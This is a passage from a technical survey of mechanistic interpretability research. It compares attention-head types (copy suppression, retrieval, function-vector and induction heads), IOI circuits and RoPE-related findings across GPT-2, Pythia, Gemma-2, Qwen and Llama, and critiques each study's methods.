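In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explain what head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, a negative name mover in the IOI task, does outside that task. When earlier layers are about to predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. They attribute 76.9% of the head's impact to this behavior. Their account is one of the most complete for any head, but it covers only one head, in a model without rotary embeddings, grouped-query attention or RMSNorm.

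The closest evidence for copy suppression in a GQA model comes from Elhelo and Geva, who found suppressive heads in Llama-3.1 using only the OV matrices. Copy suppression also requires the head to attend to a word because the model is about to predict it, which depends on the QK matrix.

To look for copy suppression in Gemma-2-2B, one could start with heads whose $G_2 W_{OV} G_1$ gives most tokens a strongly negative score for themselves. One would then use a word's unembedding direction as the query and check whether it matches the key of the same word. Under RoPE, the match has to hold at many offsets. Finally, one would remove the head's own output rather than the value it shares with other heads.

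Retrieval heads have been tested much more widely across architectures. In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu et al. (2024) hid a sentence in a long text and had models answer a question about it. They scored each head by how often, as the model copied a token from the hidden sentence, the head attended most to that token. High-scoring heads appeared in all four model families tested and always made up less than 5% of the total. Removing them made models miss the sentence, but removing other heads at random did not.

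Gema and colleagues' ablations test the heads' causal role in models that combine RoPE, GQA and RMSNorm, though on answers that require some inference. Qwen3-8B's score fell to zero after 50 heads were ablated, about 4% of its 1,152 query heads. That share is close to the limit Wu and colleagues reported for literal copying. So the effect carries over to these models, and the rough share of heads involved may too. A score based on behavior can't show how the QK matrices find the right passage.

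### Function-vector heads

A prompt such as "hot: cold, fast: slow, good:" leads a model to answer with an antonym. Todd and colleagues showed in 2024 that a few heads in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, carry a summary of the task, which they called a function vector. Adding these heads' outputs to the prompt "good:" makes the model answer "bad" without any examples. The researchers chose the heads by patching each one's output into prompts with scrambled answers and measuring how far this restored the right answer.

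Adler and colleagues repeated the procedure in Gemma-2-2B with the ten best heads for each task, and tested it on 120 held-out questions:

| Task | GPT-J, Todd and colleagues' heads | Gemma-2-2B, heads chosen the same way |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 86% | 79% |
| Capitals | 76% | 90% |
| Past tense | 100% | 80% |

This is a causal test in Gemma-2-2B, which has all three features, and it gives the most direct evidence that any of the head types covered here transfers to that model. It shows that the heads' outputs are enough to set the task when amplified by a factor of 10 in Gemma and 2 in GPT-J. When the outputs were summed into one vector and added at a single layer, as in the original method, the Gemma figures were 57%, 91% and 47%.

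In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) removed function-vector heads and induction heads from 12 models in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 families to test whether the models need them. Few-shot performance depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in the larger models. But none of the 12 models uses GQA, so the evidence that function-vector heads are necessary comes from different architectures than the evidence that they are sufficient in Gemma.

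The relative depth of these heads is more consistent across models than that of induction heads. In Gemma-2-2B, they cluster in layers 12 to 15 of 26, and head 14.0 ranked first on all six tasks. In GPT-J, nine of the ten are in layers 8 to 15 of 28.

Which heads count as function-vector heads depends on the method, though, and more so in Gemma than in GPT-J. Adler and colleagues also chose heads by how far their outputs on the task prompts differed from their usual average. In GPT-J, this selection shared four to seven of its ten heads with the published list and worked equally well. In Gemma, it shared only two or three heads with the patching method's selection and favored layers 6 to 9. It did better than patching on past tense and translation into French, but much worse on capitals and currencies.

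GPT-2 small lacks the full behavior. With vectors built from the departures, it output a capital city on all 120 questions about capitals, but only one was correct. The cause is probably size rather than architecture, since GPT-2 small is much smaller than the other two models. A researcher who studied only GPT-2 small would not have found this head type.

### Do the detectors find what they look for?

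Researchers built several of these tests around heads they already knew from GPT-2 and other early models. Such a test will nearly always return some heads when applied to a new model, and how many it returns depends partly on how researchers set it up.

A percentile threshold selects a fixed share of heads, even in a model with no induction heads. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) classified a head of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as an induction head if it scored above the 95th percentile on both prefix matching and copying. About 51 of the model's 1,024 heads must pass each test. If the two scores were unrelated, two or three heads would be expected to pass both. Seven did, and a count that high would occur by chance less than 2% of the time, but the rule doesn't show which of the seven are really induction heads.

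A fixed threshold also may not suit other prompt lengths or models. Xu divides the attention a head gives to the induction target by what it would give if it spread its attention evenly, and requires a ratio of at least 50. On Xu's 256-token prompts, that is about 20% of the head's attention. On a 20-token IOI prompt, 20% is only about four times the even share, so a threshold set on long prompts would reject nearly every head. The best threshold also differed between models. A ratio between 10 and 30 suited Pythia-1B, while in OLMo-1B the two heads that mattered had ratios above 100.

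Xu's other approach is better suited to comparing architectures. It scores every head on random target positions, 500 times per model, to measure how high scores get by chance. The share of heads scoring above the 99th percentile of these random scores was 25.8% in Pythia-1B, 27.3% in OLMoE and only 4.7% in OLMo-1B. This share can therefore differ almost sixfold between models of roughly the same size, and Xu links the difference to how much of a model's attention goes to the first token.

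The number of heads searched also matters. If 1% of irrelevant heads pass a test by luck, we would expect one or two false positives in GPT-2 small, two in Gemma-2-2B and ten in Llama-3.1-8B. Reporting only the best head in each model favors models with more heads for the same reason. Luck is unlikely to explain GPT-2's successor head, which scores 87% against an average of 3%, but it is much harder to rule out for heads that barely pass.

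Control groups also need adapting. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) compares removing the top induction heads with removing random heads from outside the 300 with the highest induction scores. Gemma-2-2B has only 208 heads, so this rule would leave none to choose from. Drawing the random heads from the same layers, as Xu does, works in a model of any size.

With GQA, heads of the same type can appear in pairs, because every query head in a group can use a key that holds the right information. Seven heads recur in Gemma-2-2B's function-vector lists, and four of them form two complete groups, 13.4 with 13.5 and 14.0 with 14.1. Given how many of the seven are in each layer, this would happen by chance about 6% of the time, so it is suggestive at best. In a clear counterexample from the survey, head 4.4 is an induction head and ranks seventh, while head 4.5, which shares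 its keys and values, is the third most predictable head in the model.

Using several tests that make different assumptions answers the objection better than any single threshold, provided their results agree. Induction heads do fairly well by this standard, since a method that didn't test for repeated tokens still ranked Gemma-2-2B's head 15.0 third. But *The Readout Shortcut*, which scored heads by multiplying prefix matching by copying on strings of digits and mathematical symbols, found that Gemma's top induction head was 18.6, with a score of 0.44. If its model is Gemma-2-2B or a fine-tuned version of it, two reasonable tests both find induction heads in the model but differ on which is strongest.

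## Do whole circuits carry over?

Gemma-2-2B has induction heads and heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token, but it may not connect them the way GPT-2 does. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, duplicate-token and induction heads feed the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers. Another model could contain all of these head types and solve the task without some of the links between them.

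### IOI in Pythia, across training and scale

Tigges and colleagues tested the links in Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training. At each point they found a circuit with EAP-IG, keeping the fewest edges that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. They then used path patching to measure how much of each step ran through the expected heads:

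$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{effect of ablating the heads with the expected role}}{\text{effect of ablating everything that could feed the same receivers}}$$

A share near 100% for the link from S-inhibition heads to name movers would mean that the name movers depend almost entirely on the S-inhibition heads. The shares were generally above 50%, and the heads that write the answer to the logits accounted for more than 70%. After the circuit formed, these figures stayed roughly stable for the rest of training, and they were high at every model size.

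Individual heads were less stable. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, head 5.9 stopped being a successor head just as head 11.0 became one. The model's performance on the tasks held up through these changes. Because heads can change roles during training, a label such as "4.6 is a name mover" can apply to only some checkpoints.

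The wiring also differs. The circuit in Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads, although the larger models' circuits do. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the logit of the correct name in GPT-2 small, help Pythia get the right answer. By the time these heads act, Pythia already predicts both names strongly, and the heads lower the logit of the one that has appeared more often, without using the S-inhibition heads' output. Pythia can therefore also reach "Mary" by promoting both names and then suppressing "John".

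One could reasonably call this a different algorithm that shares some parts with GPT-2's, although Tigges and colleagues call the overall algorithm the same. We can't tell from their 70% figure how much each route contributes, because it counts name movers and copy-suppression heads together. Their selection of heads also favors known roles. To be selected, a head had to score above 10% on the test for its type, and ablating it had to lower the logit difference. Any head doing something unfamiliar therefore falls in the unexplained part of the effect.

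Since Pythia has neither GQA nor RMSNorm, the result shows only that most of the IOI wiring can survive partial RoPE.

### Tracing a circuit from one forward pass

ACC++, the method by Franco and colleagues that moves the rotation into the token vectors, makes it possible to trace GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B in the same way. It starts from the components that directly raise the logit of the correct name and works backwards. For each head it reaches, and the pair of tokens that the head connects, it does the following:

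1. Split the residual stream at the attending token into the outputs of all earlier components.
2. Project each output onto each of the head's singular directions. Every combination of a component and a direction is a candidate signal.
3. Score each candidate by its effect on the attention weight after the softmax, using integrated gradients. A signal that raises the scores of all tokens equally gets no credit.
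4. Remove candidates, highest score first, until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The removed candidates are the signals that explain the head's attention.

ACC++ repeats this for the attended token's side and then for every head that supplied a signal. For IOI, the threshold is 2.5 times the attention a token would get if the head spread its attention evenly, or about 17% on a prompt of 15 tokens. The method needs no second prompt and gets all its activations from one forward pass. However, it doesn't trace what made an MLP produce its output, so any path that reaches an MLP ends there.

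The search is much larger in Gemma-2-2B than in GPT-2. A head in layer 18 has 163 earlier components and 256 singular directions, which gives about 42,000 candidates. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has about 7,600. In Gemma-2, the split in step 1 also has to use the fixed-denominator shares.

| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI: nodes | 85 | 76 | 87 |
| IOI: edges | 154 | 147 | 215 |
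| IOI: nodes with the older ACC method | 205 | 123 | 688 |
| Pronoun gender: nodes | 27 | 33 | 8 |
| Later year: nodes | 45 | 43 | Not reported |
| Interpretable IOI signals | 63% | 50% | 31% |

In the pronoun task, the model has to continue "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" with "he". In the year task, it has to complete a war's end year so that it falls after the start year.

The three IOI circuits have almost the same number of nodes, but that doesn't show they are the same circuit. A node here is a head attending between two particular tokens, so one head can count several times. The older method's 205 nodes in GPT-2 small outnumber the model's 144 heads and 12 MLPs combined. Because heads can repeat, the 85 nodes aren't comparable to the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found.

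The match in size also depends on the method and the task, so circuit size is poor evidence for or against a shared mechanism. With the older version of ACC, Gemma's IOI circuit was more than three times as large as GPT-2's, but on the pronoun task ACC++ finds a Gemma circuit less than a third the size of GPT-2's. Even within the Pythia family, Tigges and colleagues found using EAP-IG that larger models tended to have larger IOI circuits (correlation 0.72).

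Franco and colleagues also compared their circuits with reference circuits and report a high overlap, about as high as the older ACC's. This comparison is most informative in GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues had worked out the circuit by hand. To test causality, Franco and colleagues removed some of the traced signals during IOI. This often changed the model's performance, even though the residual stream kept a cosine similarity close to 0.99 to the original. Removing random signals had much weaker effects. These tests support a causal role for the individual signals, but they don't measure how well a traced circuit does the task by itself, as Wang and colleagues did to get their 87%.

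### Why are fewer signals interpretable in Gemma?

Franco and colleagues tested whether a signal was interpretable by finding the passages of ordinary text in which it was strongest. One language model described what the top 40 passages had in common. A second model judged whether that description fitted each of 40 passages, 20 from the top of the list and 20 chosen at random. A signal counted as interpretable if the judge accepted the top passages significantly more often than the random ones. The judge's median accuracy was 0.70 for GPT-2 small, 0.65 for Pythia-160M and 0.60 for Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

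Gemma-2-2B has roughly 20 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, its heads have four times as many directions, and Google trained it on different text. Because of these differences, comparing the two models is not enough to show that newer architectures are harder to interpret. The drift of singular directions under RoPE could also make the passages for one signal look unrelated, which would be a fault of the measurement rather than of the model.

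The number of signals also differs between models. The 100 IOI prompts in this test produced 13,406 signals in GPT-2 small, 15,316 in Pythia-160M and 22,223 in Gemma-2-2B. At the percentages above, that is about 84, 77 and 69 interpretable signals per prompt. The number of interpretable signals therefore falls by only about a fifth from GPT-2 small to Gemma, and most of the fall in the percentage comes from Gemma's extra uninterpretable signals. Some of those extra signals may be weak and matter little.

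Running the same test on Pythia-2.8B would help separate the effects of size and architecture. That model has the same design as Pythia-160M and is about as large as Gemma-2-2B. If its share also fell to around 30%, size would be the better explanation.

### Name order in GPT-2, wording in Pythia

Because ACC++ gives a separate circuit for every prompt, it can show how much the circuit varies within one model. Franco and colleagues used 3,000 IOI prompts with 15 wordings. In half of them the name that recurs came first ("John and Mary ... John"), and in half it came second ("Mary and John ... John"). They described each circuit as a set of edges, each labelled with its singular direction, and defined the distance between two circuits as

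$$d = 1 - \frac{\text{number of items in both circuits}}{\text{number of items in either circuit}}$$

Two 150-item circuits that share 100 items have a distance of 0.5. GPT-2 small's circuits formed two clean clusters, one for each name order, and wording made no clear difference. Pythia-160M's circuits formed many small clusters that followed the wording instead.

The result for GPT-2 small fits Wang and colleagues' finding from patching that the S-inhibition heads mostly signal where the repeated name first appeared. ACC++ finds name mover 9.9 in the circuits for both name orders, but the signals it receives at the last position differ so much between the orders that their cosine similarity is negative. When the correct name comes second, four heads mark it with a signal labeled "second item in a parallel pair", and S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the last position. When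 the correct name comes first, this route is missing and name mover 9.9 relies on vaguer cues about sentence structure. These descriptions come from one representative prompt for each name order and from a language model's labels, so they are suggestive at best.

In Pythia-160M, the IOI circuit differs between wordings partly because some prompts contain "to" twice. In "While Jack and Lewis were commuting to the station, Jack gave a stack to", head 4.5 attends from the second "to" to itself and marks it as the one that introduces the recipient. With "working at the store" there is only one "to", and this part of the circuit is absent. Most other heads do the same job under both wordings, so this looks like one mechanism with an extra step for a harder sentence rather than a second IOI circuit.

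Gemma-2-2B fits neither pattern. Its circuits tend to separate by name order, but without a sharp boundary. Several clusters mix both name orders and wordings. Two typical circuits for similar wordings shared only some of their signals: head 5.0 received almost identical signals in both circuits, while the signals to heads 1.4 and 8.1 were nearly unrelated from one circuit to the other. Franco and colleagues suggest that Gemma responds to finer details of the prompt than the name order and wording they varied.

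Part of this could be noise. By their count, Gemma-2-2B has about 6 million possible combinations of an edge and a direction, nine times as many as GPT-2 small. When a model has more ways to carry the same information, two circuits that do the same thing will overlap less. Coarser descriptions that list only the heads or the edges should be less affected, but they generally separated the prompts less well. Tracing the same prompt with a different pair of names would show how large the distance is when nothing important has changed.

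### The same task in other languages

Translation changes a prompt more than rewording does, so it is a harder test of whether a circuit is general. Franco and colleagues translated IOI into Spanish, French and Portuguese and traced 800 prompts in Gemma-2-2B and in mGPT, a multilingual model built on GPT-2's code. In both models, most of the same heads and MLPs were active in all four languages. Franco and colleagues cite a consistent earlier result from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), who found that a model can use the same components for IOI in two languages.

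The signals were less uniform. In mGPT, the circuits grouped first by name order, then by language within each group. In Gemma-2-2B, they grouped by language, and name order made no visible difference. The two models with learned position vectors, GPT-2 small and mGPT, both sort IOI prompts by name order, while the two rotary models don't clearly do so. This could be because learned position vectors make "first name" and "second name" easy to signal, but a comparison of four models that also differ in size and training data can't establish that.

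The distance between two languages' circuits also correlated with how different the languages are in syntax (0.83 in mGPT and 0.80 in Gemma-2-2B) and in ancestry (0.88 and 0.84). But these correlations come from only six pairs of languages, and three of those match English with a Romance language, so anything that sets English apart from the other three languages would produce a strong correlation.

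Subject-verb agreement is a second example in Gemma. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) used activation patching and direct logit attribution to study how the first-generation Gemma 2B picks a singular or plural verb in English and Spanish. The circuits for the two languages were highly consistent. One attention head writes the subject's number as a direction in the residual stream, and neurons in later layers read it and promote the matching verb form. Changing this direction could flip the predicted verb from singular to plural, and the direction from one language worked in the other.

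Such a head is to be expected. After "The keys on the cabinet", the model has to produce "are" even though the current word is singular. Only attention can bring in information from "keys", so any transformer that gets this right needs at least one head to do it. The more informative findings are that a single direction carries grammatical number and that both languages share it. Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia relies mostly on MLPs for this task, with little activity in attention heads, which is compatible with one head feeding many neurons.

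Ferrando and Costa-jussà report similar behavior in other Gemma 1 and Gemma 2 models, but caution that the results may not extend to other model families or to more distant languages. Gemma 1 has neither the post-norm nor the soft-caps of Gemma 2, so if the mechanism is the same in both generations, it doesn't depend on those features.

A later study, *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), includes Swedish as a control, which the English-Spanish comparison lacks. Spanish verbs change with the person and number of the subject, while Swedish uses "talar" for every person in the present tense. A component that is equally important in both languages can't have the role of choosing the verb's ending.

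### Comparing numbers in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) compared circuits in six newer models from three families. The prompts were questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:", and every model got at least 98% of them right. The researchers paired each prompt whose answer is "Yes" with a "No" version that swaps the two numbers, then copied one head's output at the last position from the "Yes" prompt into the "No" prompt. A score of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference for "Yes".

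| Model | Strongest head | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24.5 (0.37) | 24.7 (0.20) | 24.0 (0.07) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17.1 (0.32) | 17.11 (0.28) | 15.9 (0.17) |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.5 (0.33) | 23.0 (0.17) | 27.8 (0.16) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.15 (0.22) | 20.1 (0.13) | 18.4 (0.12) |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 15.4 (0.23) | 13.21 (0.09) | 31.3 (0.07) |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 25.8 (0.08) | 38.14 (0.07) | 31.3 (0.07) |

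In all six models, patching at the first digit of either number changed the answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, heads 24.5 and 24.7 were also the two strongest for numbers of two and eight digits, so the result isn't specific to four-digit numbers. Path patching showed that head 20.12 feeds both. Head 24.5 mainly drives a neuron that promotes "Yes", and head 24.7 mainly drives one that promotes "No".

Bhardia and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to see where the answer first appears in the residual stream. In the Qwen models, the "Yes" and "No" prompts were mixed in the two largest components before the strongest head's layer and separate after it. In Llama, they were already separate by layer 13, two layers before the strongest head. In Gemma-2-9B, they were partly separate by layer 18, seven layers before the strongest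 head. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that Qwen models compute the comparison in one or two heads, while in Llama and Gemma it emerges earlier and is spread over many components.

The patching scores support this for Gemma but not for Llama. Llama's strongest head scores 2.6 times as high as its second, a larger gap than in any of the Qwen models. Qwen2.5-7B has a flatter distribution than Llama, and the top two heads in Qwen3-1.7B score almost the same. The claim that Llama differs from Qwen therefore rests mainly on PCA.

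PCA is a weak tool for this, because the direction that separates "Yes" from "No" may not be among the two along which the vectors vary most. Separation in the top two components shows that the information is present, but it can also be present without appearing there. In Qwen2.5-3B, the output of head 20.12 affects the answer through head 24.5, so layer 24 receives something relevant from earlier layers, though this could be information about the digits rather than a finished comparison. A linear classifier trained on the residual stream at each layer would be a better test, and could be run the same way in all six models.

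The Qwen models also share less structure than the summary suggests. The strongest link between heads scored 0.40 in Qwen3-1.7B and 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3B, but only 0.06 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.02 in Qwen3-4B. For Qwen3-4B, activation patching picked out head 22.5, but the path-patching results list head 22.6. In Qwen2.5-3B, one head clearly feeds both a "Yes" branch and a "No" branch, but this pattern is less clear in the other models.

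If the difference between families is real, RoPE, GQA and RMSNorm can't explain it, because all six models use them. Qwen3 also dropped Qwen2.5's attention biases and added normalized queries and keys, so whatever the two generations have in common doesn't depend on those features. This points toward training data or training method, which models from one company are likely to share. Bhardia and colleagues didn't run path patching on Llama or Gemma because they had no clear set of heads to use as receivers, so these models might have a more distributed circuit that went unnoticed.

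### How much depends on the description

Circuits in different models match best when they are described coarsely. "A head attends to the right name and copies it" is true of GPT-2 and Pythia, and probably of any transformer that solves IOI mainly through attention, since the name has to reach the last position. At the level of particular signals, even two prompts in the same model can differ. The most informative claims fall between these levels and describe links that a model could have done without. The link from S-inhibition heads to name movers is one of these, because Pythia's copy-suppression heads reject "John" in another way. This link appears in every Pythia model from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which is better evidence of a shared algorithm than the presence of name movers.

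The choice of prompts for patching can determine which components are found. Tigges and colleagues replaced the second "John" with "Mary", while Wang and colleagues used prompts with three unrelated names. The prompt with "Mary" still contains a repeated name, so a head that signals only that the current name is a repeat, not which name it is, would give the same output on both prompts, and the method would leave it out. With three unrelated names, the head's output would change. This difference may explain why Pythia-160M seems to lack duplicate-token heads, and researchers need to rule it out before they attribute the apparent absence to the architecture.

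Circuits can also differ because the methods measure different things. Patching methods test whether a component changes the answer, while ACC++ tests whether a signal changes where a head attends. A head can attend somewhere without much effect on the answer, so a component can be in one method's circuit and missing from the other's even when both are correct. The circuits that benchmark methods find for IOI in Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 show that a small set of edges can reproduce the behavior, but they don't show the role of each head. Venkatesh's ablations in Qwen2.5 rank heads by how much damage ablating them causes, but don't test the links between them.

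Gemma-2-2B still lacks the kind of test that Tigges and colleagues ran on Pythia. Two of the three steps are straightforward to measure. The name movers affect the logits through their own outputs, and the S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries, which no other head shares. The step from duplicate-token and induction heads to S-inhibition heads is harder to measure because it runs partly through values that two query heads share. It therefore needs both a shared and an ungrouped patch. Running the same prompts through Pythia-2.8B would allow a comparison with a model of about the same size.

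## Which findings depend on the architecture?

An attention head has a role, such as attending to the previous token, and an implementation, the way its weights produce that behavior. A new architecture can rule out one implementation while still allowing heads to perform the same role. The best evidence that a design feature matters comes from training two models that differ only in that feature, because released models differ in many other ways.

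### How GPT-2 favors nearby tokens

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, worked out from weights alone why heads in GPT-2 small's first layer attend to nearby tokens. The input to that layer at position $i$ is just a token embedding $e_i$ plus a learned position vector $p_i$. With LayerNorm's fixed parts folded into the attention weights, only the division by a standard deviation $\sigma$ remains, and the attention score is a sum of six terms:

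$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i^\top W e_j + p_i^\top W p_j + p_i^\top W e_j + e_i^\top W p_j}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j} + \frac{b^\top e_j + b^\top p_j}{\sigma_j}$$

Here $W$ is the folded QK matrix and $b$ is the query bias multiplied by the key weights. Two terms depend only on position. The term $b^\top p_j$ rises steadily along the text, so it is highest for the most recent tokens a head can see. The term $p_i^\top W p_j$ oscillates but is also high when $j$ is close to $i$. After the softmax, their sum concentrates attention on the few most recent tokens.

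For head 0.7, the prediction from position resembled the attention Kamoda and colleagues measured on web text. The head's token-to-token term, $e_i^\top W e_j$, is also high for word fragments that belong together. For the fragment "iens", the highest-scoring of all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary is " sap", which completes the word "sapiens". The prediction failed for head 0.1, one of the duplicate-token heads in the IOI circuit, because that head's token-to-token term is much larger and peaks when the two tokens are identical.

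Gemma-2 has no position vectors and no query bias, so only the token-to-token term remains in its first-layer attention scores. Distance affects this term through the rotation inside $W$. The missing terms include $b^\top e_j$, which gives rare tokens more attention in GPT-2's head 0.7 (the term's rank correlation with token frequency is −0.68).

### Fast and slow pairs in Gemma 7B

In the first-generation Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found heads that rely on the fastest-rotating pairs of dimensions to attend purely by position. In the first layer, head 5 attends to the current token and head 8 to the previous one.

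They also prove that a rotary head can do this as sharply as one likes. In their construction for a previous-token head, every token has the same query $\psi$, and every key is $\psi$ rotated one step ahead, which puts the highest score at offset 1. Making $\psi$ longer widens the gap between that score and the scores at all other offsets. Slowly rotating pairs of dimensions help little, because their scores barely differ between neighboring tokens.

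A single head with no position encoding cannot learn this pattern. If a text repeats one token, all the keys are equal, so the head spreads its attention evenly. Several layers might still infer positions, since each token can attend to a different number of earlier ones.

Barbero and colleagues compared the scores in Gemma 7B with the highest scores possible for vectors of the same length. The listed scores reach 70% to 91% of this limit in the two heads that attend to the current token, one in the first layer and one in the last, but only 18% to 45% in the previous-token head. The construction describes the current-token heads well and the previous-token head less closely, although the previous token still scores far above the current one in that head.

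Barbero and colleagues think that the slow pairs, where Gemma 7B's queries and keys are longest, carry content. Their clearest example is a head that attends to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the BOS token. The head uses fast pairs to detect the apostrophe's position, and a slow pair, which turns by about 0.0002 radians per token, to distinguish BOS from other tokens. In that slow pair, nearly all tokens have the same query, which adds about 25 to the score for BOS and subtracts about 85 from the score for any other token, before the usual scaling.

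Barbero and colleagues prove that a head with a single rotary pair can't reliably attend to a chosen token in an arbitrarily long text, because even a slow pair eventually rotates out of alignment. The numbers they report for the apostrophe head imply that the contribution to BOS stays positive up to an offset of about 11,000 tokens, so the head works throughout Gemma 7B's 8,192-token context.

The same general pattern appears in Llama 3.1 8B, which uses GQA and a rotary base of 500,000. Its queries and keys are also longest in the slow pairs, and one head in the last layer uses fast pairs to attend to the current token. The pattern is therefore less likely to be peculiar to Gemma 7B, but both are released models, and neither has an otherwise identical version without RoPE for comparison. The analysis would take little compute to repeat on Gemma-2-2B.

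Gemma-2's local layers further limit content matching. In every second layer, heads can attend only to the latest 4,096 tokens, so they can't attend to a matching word 5,000 tokens back, whatever score the QK matrix gives it. The slowest rotary pair in Gemma-2-2B turns by only about 25 degrees over a local window and 50 degrees over the full context. A claim that a head finds content at any distance therefore needs testing in the global layers, with long texts.

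### Training with less rotation

If slow pairs carry content, a model should do as well or better with p-RoPE, which leaves them unrotated. Barbero and colleagues trained their 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch, changing only which pairs rotate or how fast. They report perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better:

| Pairs that rotate | Wikipedia | FlanV2 (instructions) |
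|---|---|---|
| None | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| Fastest quarter | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| Fastest three quarters | 4.441 | 6.442 |
| Slowest three quarters | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| All | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| All, with base 500,000 | 4.449 | 6.459 |

Rotating only the fastest quarter gives 83% of the benefit of full rotation on Wikipedia and 66% on FlanV2, which is good evidence that most of the benefit comes from fast rotation.

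The case against rotating the slowest pairs is weaker. Compared with full rotation, leaving them unrotated improved perplexity by 0.5% on Wikipedia and made practically no difference on FlanV2. Leaving the fastest quarter unrotated instead also slightly improved perplexity on Wikipedia. Barbero and colleagues report one number per setting and no repeated runs, so we don't know how much these figures vary by chance.

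Kirouane ran a similar test in much smaller models. Removing all rotation raised the loss by 0.101 in Greek and 0.133 in English, while rotating only half the dimensions raised it by 0.018 and 0.023. These results come from a single seed, and the 0.018 increase in Greek is about as large as the variation between seeds in Kirouane's other comparisons. In Barbero and colleagues' models, removing rotation raised the loss by 0.085 on Wikipedia and 0.031 on FlanV2, in the same units.

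Neither experiment examined attention heads. With the fastest quarter of the pairs unrotated, the fastest remaining pair turns by 0.1 radians per token, so a sharp previous-token head would need queries and keys with much larger norms. The model might have learned such heads, found another way to use the previous token, or done without it. Running a previous-token test on these models would show which of these happened, and would reveal RoPE's effect on heads far better than comparing GPT-2 with Gemma.

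### Very large query and key values

In *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*, Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured the size of each dimension of a head's queries and keys over a whole text. They called a dimension massive if it was more than five times the head's average. In models with RoPE, including Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2, massive dimensions were concentrated in the slowly rotating pairs of dimensions, at similar places in different heads. The pattern was present in the first layer but didn't appear in the value vectors. GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT, which don't use RoPE, showed no such concentration.

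Jin and colleagues conclude that RoPE causes the concentration. Their closest comparison is between GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX, which they describe as differing only in RoPE. But GPT-NeoX is also much larger, and it runs attention and MLP in parallel rather than in sequence. The explanation is plausible, since the large values are in the dimension pairs that RoPE disturbs least, but testing it requires two models trained under the same conditions, one with RoPE and one without.

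Jin and colleagues tested what the large values do by replacing the largest entry of each query and key with an average while the model read its prompt. In Gemma-2-9B, accuracy on school math problems fell from 81.3% to 15.1%, and the model could no longer find a number hidden in a text. Accuracy on questions about which country a city is in fell only from 99.7% to 76.4%. They conclude that these values matter much more for understanding the context than for recalling facts.

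The intervention may be too destructive to support that conclusion. When the model classified film reviews as positive or negative, its accuracy fell from 94.7% to 1.8%. Guessing would get about half right, so the model had mostly stopped giving usable answers. The control replaced the smallest entries, which probably changed the attention scores far less. A fairer control would change the queries and keys by the same amount in other dimensions.

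The large values may also be partly responsible for attention to the BOS token. In Gemma 7B's apostrophe head, the slow pair with large, nearly constant queries directs attention to BOS by default. Replacing it would spread attention over irrelevant words, which could harm performance on long prompts more than on short factual questions. Measuring attention to BOS before and after the replacement would test this.

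### How GPT-2 builds an attention sink

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a lot of attention but contributes little content. Softmax makes each row of attention weights sum to one, so a head must attend to some token even when none is relevant.

Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, traced the sink in GPT-2 small to its query bias. The amount that this bias adds to a token's attention score is exceptionally large for the first token. The first MLP turns the first position vector into a vector with huge values in three of the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. The key weights in most later layers are arranged so that these three dimensions line up with the query bias. Ran-Milo and colleagues tested each part on 300 texts of 40 tokens, measuring the average attention that tokens in the second half give to the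 first token:

| Change to GPT-2 small | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the second position vector | 0.017 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Skip all MLPs | 0.283 |
| Remove the three dimensions from the key weights | 0.367 |
| Remove three random dimensions from the key weights | 0.563 |

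The sink therefore depends on the first position vector and hardly at all on which word comes first. Swapping the processed versions of the first two position vectors in the first MLP's output reduced attention to the first token to 0.035. Swapping the raw versions in the same output left it at 0.557, so later layers rely on the version processed by the MLP. This explanation is incomplete, because 45% of the sink remains without any query bias.

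Kamoda and colleagues describe another contribution in the first layer. The first position vector varies far more across its entries than the other position vectors do, so LayerNorm divides it by a larger number. If the first token's score would otherwise be strongly negative, this division brings the score closer to zero and raises the token's share of attention. Ran-Milo and colleagues left the first three layers out of their measurements, so the two explanations don't conflict.

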